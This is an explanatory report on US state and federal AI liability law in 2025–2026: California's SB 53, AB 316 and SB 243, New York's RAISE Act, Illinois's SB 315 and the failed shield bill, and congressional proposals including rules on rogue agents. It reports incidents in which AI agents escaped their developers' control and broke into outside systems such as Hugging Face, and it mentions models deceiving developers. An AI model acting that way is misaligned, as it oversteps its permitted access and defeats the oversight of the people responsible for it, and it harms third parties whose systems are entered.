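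The law professor Paul Ohm disagrees. He told a US Senate hearing on 30 September that the attack was a "concrete example" of AI agents exposing gaps in the law on cyberattacks (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). Ohm wants victims of cyberattacks by AI agents to have an express right to sue developers, and senators were already planning a bill on liability for agents. Fortune (2026) had reported in August that it was unclear whether the law treated OpenAI's agents as an extension of the company. A single court ruling might resolve that uncertainty without a new statute.

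The incidents make a better case for disclosure rules. Hugging Face had thousands of recorded actions and skilled investigators, but still could not tell whose models had attacked it until OpenAI came forward. A small business or a hospital would have been even less likely to find out, and a victim who cannot identify the attacker has nobody to sue. Such a victim would not be helped by easier proof of causation, but would need developers to keep records of what their agents do and notify the people those agents affect. OpenAI has done this largely on its own terms.

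For catastrophic harm, the objection has lost some force but still stands. Nobody has reported a death from these break-ins, and the known damage is far below the $500 million threshold in SB 1047. The break-ins show that an agent can escape its developer's control and get into other people's computers, but not how likely such an escape is to kill people. The companies also slowed some of their work without any new liability rule. OpenAI, for example, accepted research delays while it tightened security. Opponents can cite this as a sign that embarrassment is enough to make companies more careful. Supporters can answer that the embarrassment came only after hundreds of agents had spent days inside another company's systems.

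California's lawsuit may produce better evidence than legislators have had so far, because the state can demand internal records and question OpenAI's employees under oath. If the case goes to trial, much of that material should become public. If OpenAI settles first, the public may see only what the settlement requires the company to publish.

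## What state legislatures passed instead

The experts Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047 recommended transparency and did not propose new liability rules. State legislators have mostly done the same. Between September 2025 and July 2026, California, New York and Illinois each enacted a law that makes the largest AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. None of these laws gives injured people a right to sue or changes what they must prove. California also enacted two liability rules in October 2025, but one only removes a single defence and the other covers only companion chatbots.

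### California's SB 53

Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 1047, wrote SB 53 in response to the experts' report, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Like SB 1047, the law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Public Press counted five such developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

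These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law protects employees in safety roles who warn of serious danger.

SB 53 omits all of SB 1047's liability provisions, including the duty of reasonable care and the attorney general's power to recover damages. The attorney general can only seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation when a developer fails to make a required disclosure or report, makes a false statement about its risks, or breaks its own safety plan.

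The Public Press calculates that a $1 million fine for an accident that kills 50 people comes to $20,000 per life. But SB 53's fines penalize developers for breaking its rules and don't compensate victims. A developer that missed a reporting deadline could owe a fine for an incident that the victims survived, while one that fully followed its plan would owe nothing under the law even if its model killed 50 people. The families of those killed would still have to sue under ordinary tort law.

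Legislators weakened the bill between July 2025 and its passage. By early September, they had cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and deleted the requirement for outside audits, although the experts had recommended outside assessments. They had also limited the duty to report stolen model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, to thefts that result in death or injury. One change made the bill stricter by lowering the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe from 100 to 50. Wiener's spokesperson said the amendments came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, safety experts and others, but Wiener's office would not say who had asked for which.

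Anthropic was the only large developer to support the bill publicly. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that complied with federal or international frameworks as complying with California's rules. The Assembly passed the bill 57 to 7 on 12 September, the Senate passed it 29 to 8 the next day, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

The Senate had approved the final version of SB 1047 by almost the same margin as SB 53, 30 to 9. California's senators were therefore about as willing to vote for liability as for transparency, but the governor treated the two bills differently. He had less reason to fear SB 53. Wiener called it "very light touch", and the leading developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily.

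### New York's RAISE Act and the strict liability bills

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and that version went further than California's law. It prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and it gave state officials access to most of what companies redacted from their safety plans. But it expressly ruled out private lawsuits, and it had already lost a requirement for outside audits because of industry opposition, according to the newsletter Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*

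Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments brought the text close to SB 53. They dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The ban mattered most for liability because, although only the attorney general could have enforced it, it would have given courts a rule that releasing some models is wrongful in itself, whatever the company has published about them.

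Other bills in New York and Rhode Island would have gone much further and put greater liability on developers. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who favours strict liability for AI developers, worked on them with lawmakers in both states (Munis 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Neither state had enacted them by April 2026, when Weil was arguing against an Illinois bill that would have reduced developers' liability.

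New York's legislators found it easier to agree on RAISE than on strict liability because RAISE required documents that the companies mostly had already. To pass a strict liability bill, legislators have to decide who should pay for a disaster that hasn't happened, including when the developer was careful.

### AB 316 and the defence that the AI acted alone

AB 316, introduced by Assemblymember Maggy Krell, took effect in January 2026. Its one-sentence rule applies to lawsuits against anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. The defendant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

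Air Canada made the best-known attempt at this defence when it told the tribunal in Jake Moffatt's case that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, found no case in which the defence had succeeded. The bill therefore removed a defence that had never worked, and this is probably the main reason it passed. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, wrote to the committee that the bill would not make cases easier for plaintiffs to prove.

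SB 1047 had 165 registered opponents, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The committee listed two for AB 316, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce. Neither defended the argument that an AI can be to blame. They worried that judges might read the bill as a ban on any evidence about how the AI had behaved. A defendant may need that evidence to show that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that someone else was partly at fault. The committee replied that defendants could still present such evidence, and the final law says so.

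That clause limits how much AB 316 can achieve. If the patient with internal bleeding sued the pharmacy, the pharmacy could not argue that the chatbot had decided by itself to recommend ibuprofen. But it could use the same facts to argue that nobody could have foreseen such an answer from a chatbot that had passed its tests. This second argument would help the model's developer more than the pharmacy.

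### SB 243 and companion chatbots

SB 243, by State Senator Steve Padilla, does create a new right to sue. It covers companion chatbots, which are designed to keep people company in human-like conversation. An operator must tell users they are talking to an AI if they might reasonably think otherwise, and must have a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If it knows a user is a minor, it must also take measures against sexually explicit images and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break.

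Anyone injured because an operator broke these rules can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. A parent suing for negligence can also show that the law required a suicide protocol and the company had none, which is much easier than persuading a jury that a careful company would have had one. She still has to prove that the missing protocol contributed to her child's death, which is often the hardest part.

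Legislators could meet victims of the harm the bill addressed, which they could not do with SB 1047. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, campaigned for it. The bill also applied to only one kind of product and specified exactly what companies had to do, so they could estimate the cost of complying.

California legislators weakened SB 243 before passing it. The June 2025 version would have required annual audits and steps to stop chatbots from offering unpredictable rewards, a technique for keeping users engaged. The final version replaced the audits with a yearly report to the state and dropped the rule on rewards. On 13 October, the day he signed SB 243, Governor Newsom vetoed a tougher bill, AB 1064. It would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children if the chatbots could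 foreseeably encourage self-harm or pose certain other dangers. Newsom feared that it would in effect ban minors from using such tools.

Illinois's HB 5044 shows how much more resistance strict liability meets, even when it covers only chatbots. The bill would classify chatbots as products and make their providers strictly liable for harm. The privacy organisation EPIC (2026), which wrote the model text, testified for it in May 2026. The trade association NetChoice (2026) answered that AI outputs, unlike a defective brake pad, are dynamic and impossible to predict fully, and that Illinois already had fraud and negligence laws. Opponents of SB 243 could not argue unpredictability so easily, because a company knows whether it has a suicide protocol.

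### The Illinois contest of 2026

Illinois considered a wide range of options within a few months. In early February, two Democratic state senators introduced bills on frontier AI developers. Bill Cunningham's would shield them from liability for catastrophes, and Mary Edly-Allen's would require them to publish safety plans and undergo audits.

#### The liability shield

Cunningham's bill was SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026). It provided that a developer "shall not be held liable" for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly. Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. It had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be criminal for a person.

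To qualify, the developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a transparency report. It could skip both documents if it did not foresee the model differing materially in capabilities or risks from one it had already evaluated. A developer could also comply by signing up to the EU's safety requirements for general-purpose models or to a testing agreement with a federal agency.

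The shield would have abolished negligence claims for the most harmful incidents. Suppose a developer carelessly releases a model that helps a terrorist make a nerve agent. If the attack killed or seriously injured 90 people, victims and their families could sue the developer for negligence. If it killed or seriously injured 110, and the developer had published its documents, they could sue only if they could prove recklessness, meaning that the developer knowingly ignored a serious risk.

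OpenAI supported the bill, and Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team testified in favor of it. Cunningham described the bill as an OpenAI initiative. A company spokesperson said the approach would reduce serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. A Wired article quoted in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) described this support as a change of strategy, because OpenAI had until then mostly opposed bills that could make developers liable.

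Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the bill a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a defendant's state of mind typically does not matter for highly dangerous activities, so a rule that requires intent or recklessness sets the bar very low. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group campaigning against the bill, said that 90 percent of the Illinois residents it had polled were against exempting AI companies from liability. The poll question was one-sided, but even a much smaller majority would have worried a legislator in an election year.

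By mid-April Cunningham himself had given up on the shield. He wrote to Politico that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to contain sweeping relief for developers, according to the trade publication PPC Land (2026). He added that Illinois had always held corporations responsible for negligence.

#### OpenAI's change of position

Transformer reported that Niedermeyer sent the Illinois Senate written testimony in May saying, "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." She explained that OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards. She said the company had been "silent" on the safe harbor, and some people had mistaken this for an endorsement.

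This explanation is hard to accept because SB 3444 did not require developers to publish anything except as a condition for the shield. Without the shield, OpenAI would have had almost nothing left to support. More plausibly, the company saw that the bill had no chance and that its own reputation was suffering. Still, OpenAI did change its position, endorsing a stricter bill, SB 315, and promising to do all it could to get it passed.

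#### From SB 3261 to SB 315

In April, Anthropic was backing Edly-Allen's first bill, SB 3261. It would have required a public safety and child protection plan, incident reports and outside audits. According to Munis, it would also have made developers liable if their models caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death.

SB 315 kept the earlier bill's sponsor and its idea of compulsory audits, and Transformer describes it as the same bill under a new number. But its title and the agency that receives incident reports come from another bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026). SB 315 was originally a dormant bill that the Senate's president had filed in January 2025. In May 2026 Edly-Allen took it over and filed new text as amendments, which was quicker than starting a new bill. The new text left out the earlier bill's child protection plan and its liability for harm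 to children.

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, follows California's template closely. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer and must get access to unredacted documents. It checks whether the developer has complied with the act, including its duty to follow its own plan, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report. The auditor does not have to test the models or assess the quality of the plan.

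The act caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can seek them. Under Section 25, nothing in the act creates a private right of action. Section 30 preserves every right and remedy people have under other law, which is the opposite of what SB 3444 proposed.

The remaining opposition came mainly from trade groups. NetChoice (2026) called the audit requirement critically flawed and objected that nobody could measure terms such as "meaningful human oversight". The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, also opposed the bill. Transformer reported in *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* that Build American AI, an arm of the Leading the Future campaign network, praised the bill only after it passed.

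According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it by 110 to 0 six days later. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), senators extended the committee deadline for the shield bill, SB 3444, three times and then, on 22 May, sent it back to the Assignments Committee, where bills stay until someone moves them. In mid-June the official record still showed no committee vote on it. The bill lapses when the two-year session ends in January 2027.

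OpenAI's reversal and Anthropic's support made it easy for legislators of both parties to vote for SB 315. The companies could accept its audits because these cover duties they had largely taken on already, and Transformer read their endorsements as a sign that they did not expect the law to be onerous. The vote would have been a harder test of the legislature if the bill had exposed the companies to damages. Illinois had a small provision of that kind in SB 3261, but it was gone before the first vote.

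| Law | What it does | Who can sue | What a company may owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Requires safety plans and incident reports from the largest developers | Attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, as amended (New York) | Imposes similar duties | Attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Imposes similar duties and adds yearly outside audits | Attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
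| AB 316 (California) | Bars the defence that the AI acted autonomously | Anyone who already had a claim | Whatever existing law awards |
| SB 243 (California) | Sets safety rules for companion chatbots | Anyone injured by a breach | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees |

### Whether transparency leads to liability or replaces it

Supporters often see these laws as preparation. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, calls transparency requirements "evidence-generating policy", because nobody yet knows which harms AI will cause. The required documents could also give plaintiffs in negligence suits a standard of care to point to.

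Suppose a developer promises in its plan to test every new model for its ability to help make pathogens, and to withhold any model that fails. The company skips the test, and somebody uses the model to cause an outbreak. The victims' families could show the jury that the company itself had thought the test necessary. In California they could also argue that the company should be presumed negligent. State law presumes negligence when a defendant violates a statute and thereby causes the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent, and SB 53 requires developers to follow their plans. The company would reply that SB 53 is meant to inform the public, not to protect individuals, and no court has decided the question.

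The Illinois audits should add to this evidence. A developer must keep the auditor's unredacted report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward. The act exempts incident reports and audit papers held by the state from public-records requests, so journalists cannot get them that way. But the exemption does not cover documents that a court orders a company to produce in a lawsuit.

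Sceptics reply that developers write their own plans, and that the threat of a fine for breaking a promise gives them a reason to promise less. They add that a company that has obeyed the statute and passed its audit will tell the jury it did everything the legislature asked. Courts usually treat compliance as evidence of care, not as a complete defence, but a legislature can change that with one clause. SB 3444 would have done so by making the kind of documents that SB 53 requires a condition of immunity.

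The reporting duties may also miss the incidents that would be most useful in a lawsuit. The Illinois act has much the same gap as SB 53. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model that deceives its developer without injuring anyone counts only if it materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in might well have fallen outside both definitions, though Illinois will require large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

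Politically, the laws have so far led to more transparency but not more liability. Industry opposition kept audit requirements out of New York's act in 2025, and California dropped them the same year, but Illinois enacted them in 2026 with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project expects each stronger state law to improve safety advocates' position in negotiations over a federal one. Transformer reports that the next steps under discussion are accreditation for auditors, safety standards and compulsory outside testing of models. None of these concerns who pays after an accident, and the maximum fine for a first violation has stayed at $1 million in all three states.

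If these laws lead to liability, it will probably happen first in court. That would require a victim with a large loss, a developer that broke its own published plan, and a judge who lets the jury see the plan. Legislators could then base their arguments on an actual verdict instead of predictions.

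## Congress, preemption and the argument that existing law is enough

While California, New York and Illinois passed transparency laws, Congress passed no liability rule for AI developers. Since June 2025 its members have made at least seven proposals that would change AI liability or decide who may change it, ranging from a shield for developers to strict liability for the damage their AI agents do. Two disputes have shaped what happened to these proposals, one over whether a federal rule should override state law and the other over whether a new rule is needed at all.

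### Why federal liability rules raise the question of state law

Under the US Constitution, a federal statute preempts, or displaces, any state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also preempt state law by explicitly barring states from legislating on a subject. A federal rule can set a floor, which lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which stops them from doing so. If Congress required developers to publish safety plans, Illinois could keep its compulsory audits under a floor but not under a ceiling.

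Preemption matters more for liability than for most subjects because American tort law is almost entirely state law. A woman who got bad advice from a pharmacy's chatbot, for example, would sue under her own state's negligence law. A federal liability rule would have to replace her state claim, add to it or leave it alone. Companies that might accept a federal duty want relief from 50 state regimes in return. Consumer advocates worry that Congress will eliminate state claims without replacing them.

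That worry has a precedent. Charles Riegel sued the manufacturer Medtronic after a balloon catheter burst in his artery. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that federal approval of the device barred his claims under New York law, although federal law gave him no right to sue for damages.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The ban expressly covered civil liability rules specific to AI, but it spared general laws that treated AI like comparable technology. Ordinary negligence suits would probably have survived, while a state strict liability statute for AI developers would not. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, supported a moratorium because he feared that fragmented state liability rules would stifle innovation and hurt smaller developers. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who worked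 on strict liability bills in New York and Rhode Island, responded in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), warning that the moratorium could replace emerging forms of accountability with a vacuum.

The Senate removed the ban on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1, on an amendment by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. At a House hearing that September, according to Akin's *AI Hearings* (2025), the Republicans' witnesses still argued for preemption, while Democrats wanted to preserve common law and state safeguards. One witness, Adam Thierer of the think tank R Street, suggested that Congress could preempt state law only on certain subjects, such as frontier models and algorithmic bias.

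President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. An executive order cannot override state law by itself, so his order of 11 December 2025 directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered burdensome, and asked his advisers to draft a preemption statute that would leave some subjects, including child safety, to the states.

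The White House's March 2026 recommendations included a proposal to bar states from penalising developers when somebody else uses their models unlawfully. Such a rule could protect a developer whose careless release helped a terrorist, one of the main cases that catastrophic-risk bills address.

### Seven federal proposals

| Proposal | Sponsors and date | Effect on liability | Effect on state law | Last reported stage |
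|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Lummis (R), June 2025 | Shields developers when licensed professionals use their systems | Blocks state claims that the shield covers | Introduced |
| AI LEAD Act | Durbin (D) and Hawley (R), September 2025 | Creates federal product liability claims | Overrides only conflicting laws; states may be stricter | In the Senate Judiciary Committee |
| Trump America AI Act | Blackburn (R), March 2026 | Imposes a duty of care on developers and deployers | Overrides some AI rules; states may be stricter | Discussion draft |
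| Great American AI Act | Obernolte (R) and Trahan (D), June 2026 | Adds civil penalties for breaking transparency and audit duties | Bars laws targeting AI model development for three years | Discussion draft |
| Senate talks | Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D), September 2026 | Imposes a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks | Overrides state AI laws | Stalled without a published text |
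| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley (R) and Murphy (D), autumn 2026 | Makes developers liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment | Unclear | Introduced, by one account |
| CLAIM Act | Trahan (D), October 2026 | Makes developers liable for harm by their agents despite reasonable care | Unclear | Discussion draft |

Congress has been more receptive to narrower bills. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list from August, includes one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images without consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours. The DEFIANCE Act, which passed the Senate in January 2026, would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue the people who knowingly make or distribute them, rather than the companies that develop the technology.

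#### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the shield bill. Her office argued that outdated rules expose developers to "unbounded legal risk" even when trained professionals use their tools. According to NBC News, the shield would not cover self-driving vehicles or developers who act recklessly or commit willful misconduct.

The bill assumes that a doctor or lawyer can catch a model's mistakes if the developer publishes its known failures. That is reasonable for failures the developer has found and described, but much less so for those that more careful testing would have found, because the professional has no way to look for them. The doctor's insurer would then pay for the developer's negligence.

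#### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, took the opposite approach. U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), the AI LEAD Act, would settle by statute that an AI system is a product. The bill text, U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, gives an injured person four grounds for suing a developer:

- The developer did not take reasonable care in designing the system.
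- It did not take reasonable care to provide adequate instructions or warnings.
- The system did not live up to an express promise about it.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when someone used or misused it in a foreseeable way.

On the last ground, the developer is strictly liable even if it "exercised all possible care". The claimant still has to prove a defect, and in design claims must ordinarily show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. That showing is not required if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* points out that the bill does not expressly define this term. A court may also infer a defect when the incident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and other causes do not fully explain it.

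These rules would help the patient with internal bleeding. She could argue that a safer chatbot would have referred every question about drug interactions to a pharmacist. The developer could not defend itself by calling the model's advice an accident of training, because the bill counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of the design. The developer could still argue that even well-designed language models make mistakes, so a wrong answer alone is not evidence of a defect.

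The AI LEAD Act would also close the gap for people who lose only money, because it covers financial and reputational injury as well as physical harm. It voids contract terms that waive rights, rule out a forum or unreasonably limit liability, so it would threaten the arbitration clauses that keep many disputes out of court. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk and published its own model bill, complains that developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller businesses that cannot test or fix the underlying model. The Act would stop much of this. If the developer was in the case and able to pay, a court would have to dismiss a business that merely used the system, unless the business had altered or misused it. If the developer was insolvent or out of reach, the business would be liable in its place.

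The bill has two weaknesses when applied to the break-ins of 2026. First, it ties design defects to the time of "sale or distribution", so a developer could argue that the strict liability rule does not cover a model it was still testing. Second, although the bill mentions harm to businesses, it allows only individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general to sue, so Hugging Face would probably have had to rely on an attorney general.

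The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, endorsed the bill along with several child safety groups, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. On the Drug and Device Law blog, Bexis (2025) objected that the bill's findings blame chatbots for teenagers' deaths although no court had yet decided liability in those cases. The bill's definition of an AI system is also very broad, covering any software that uses statistical or algorithmic methods to make or facilitate recommendations, which might include a spam filter.

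The bill offers companies little in exchange for exposing them to new federal claims. It overrides state law only where the two conflict, and it lets states be stricter. Developers would therefore still face state claims and would not get the national uniformity that companies usually ask for.

#### Two drafts that would override some state laws

Senator Blackburn, who had led the removal of the ten-year ban, released her own federal framework, the Trump America AI Act, on 18 March 2026. The discussion draft, which runs to nearly 300 pages, would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes it as a move toward a product liability framework. The draft would not create the single federal rulebook it is meant to create, because it overrides only certain state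 AI rules, allows states to enact greater protections, and includes a general savings clause that may leave much of the states' ordinary law intact.

The draft would also change Section 230, the 1996 law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. According to Tech Policy Press, most lawyers think Section 230 does not protect generative AI providers, because their models help produce the content. The law still influences the debate as an example of legal protection that many legislators regret. On the day Blackburn released her draft, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation asked a Senate committee whether Congress would repeat the mistakes of Section 230 with AI (Carson (2026), in *Testimony of Brad R. Carson*).

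Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It would make the strongest state transparency and audit rules national. Large developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents and hire outside auditors, or face civil penalties and injunctions, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office. In exchange, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports.

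Four other members, two from each party, joined the release. The sponsors argued that "risks created by AI don't stop at state lines", according to DLA Piper (2026). But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Trahan had already drawn considerable criticism over preemption.

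The draft's effect on injured people depends on what "targeting" covers. A general negligence law does not target AI development, so suits under it should survive. A state law that made frontier developers strictly liable would probably count as targeting them. For three years, AI liability would then have depended on how courts applied older law, and the new federal duties would have led to penalties rather than compensation.

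#### The Senate talks on a duty of care

In September 2026 three senators were negotiating a bill on catastrophic risks: John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises the terms, which Reuters reported from unnamed aides and a lobbyist. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would override state AI laws.

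The senators may have meant a different duty of care from the one in tort law, where a breach is grounds for a lawsuit. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), they were considering letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps, which would make the duty more like a licence condition. Since nobody published a text, it was unclear whether victims of a breach could have sued, or whether they would have kept their claims under state law.

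The public disagreement was over who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz had already cancelled a committee session on the subject before the August recess. By 29 September the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January.

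Neither senator publicly blamed the duty of care for the failure. The duty may have been easier to accept than government testing, or the negotiators may not yet have reached the hard questions about it.

#### Two proposals on rogue agents

On 30 September, after OpenAI and other developers had disclosed that their agents had broken into outside systems, Hawley chaired a hearing on liability for such attacks. He said that the makers of an agent should be responsible if it crashes a hospital emergency room or shuts down a bank. He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a more specific measure, the AI Agent Accountability Act. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that the plan would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies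 or users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. The senators had introduced the bill by 1 October, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026).

Recklessness, which Illinois's shield bill would also have required, is harder to prove than carelessness. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) instead describes the bill as making developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, which sounds closer to negligence. A developer that ran a cautious test but overlooked one flaw might be liable under the reasonable-limits standard but not under recklessness.

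Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee were mostly less enthusiastic than he was. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China. Democrats talked more about mandatory safety standards than about lawsuits.

Trahan went further than Hawley. On 7 October she released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act (press release, Targeted News Service). Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them. Developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care, and the bill is the only recent federal proposal to apply strict liability specifically to agents.

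Strict liability suits these cases because the victim would not have to prove that anybody intended the break-in or that the company was careless. The victim would still have to find out whose agent it was and prove that the agent caused the loss. On the same day, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, presented a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

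### The administration's case for existing law

By the autumn of 2026, some opponents of AI regulation were praising liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". He also refused to let the government become a "liability shield" for AI labs, according to *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026). *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, also argued that existing liability laws would work better than new rules.

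The argument for relying on existing law is a serious one. Nobody yet knows which precautions work, as Anthropic argued in the debate over SB 1047, and a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to look for precautions that no regulator has thought of. If the government approved each model, a developer could also cite that approval in its defense when something went wrong. Even Paul Ohm, a law professor who wants victims of AI agents to have an express right to sue, told Hawley's hearing that the common law was "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations. He thought that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could both apply to AI companies.

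Critics mostly accept that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, agrees but sees no reason why that should rule out regulation. He quotes the investor Mark Cuban's reply to Sacks that the plan assumes someone can either pass new laws for AI or work out how to apply the current ones.

The law that Bessent and Sacks rely on is mostly state law, but the White House had spent the previous year trying to limit what states could do about AI. Its March 2026 recommendations would have protected developers from state penalties for other people's misuse of their AI. If liability is supposed to replace regulation, any preemption statute Congress passes would have to leave state tort law intact.

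### Whether existing law reaches an autonomous agent

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a developer's test and gets into a hospital's billing system. It hurts nobody and damages no equipment, but the hospital spends $400,000 finding out what it did. The hospital could try suing the developer under several existing laws.

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, lets victims sue for losses like these. But it requires intent, which the experts Stanciuc cites consider hard to attribute to an agent acting alone. The developer's employees did not mean to enter the hospital's system, and the law does not treat the agent as a person capable of intent. California's equivalent, which the nonprofit suing OpenAI relies on, raises a similar problem with the word "knowingly".

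Negligence does not require intent, but it seldom covers purely financial losses like the hospital's. The hospital could call the corrupted records damaged property, but courts have disagreed about whether data counts as property. Product liability also mainly covers injury and property damage, and the developer would also argue that it had not yet sold the model.

Finally, the hospital might compare the agent to an employee. Employers are usually liable for wrongs their staff commit at work, even if the employer was careful. But that liability depends on the employee committing a wrong, and the law does not treat software as capable of committing one. Stanciuc reports that Weil warned of this kind of gap, in which an agent could do something criminal by human standards and nobody would be liable. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, published at the end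 of October, Weil (2026) called for three changes to hold companies responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

If the agent had shut down the emergency room and a patient had died, the patient's family could have brought an ordinary negligence claim. The experts' doubts about existing law are therefore strongest for financial damage, such as a cyberattack that causes billions of dollars in losses but no deaths, and for harm by agents whose developers took reasonable care. They are weaker for a catastrophe that kills people because a developer was negligent.

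It is also unclear who was in charge of the agent. The business that deploys an agent gives it instructions and access to the company's systems, but the developer trained it. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that it is unsettled whether developers are legally responsible for securing their models against harm, or whether users share the responsibility.

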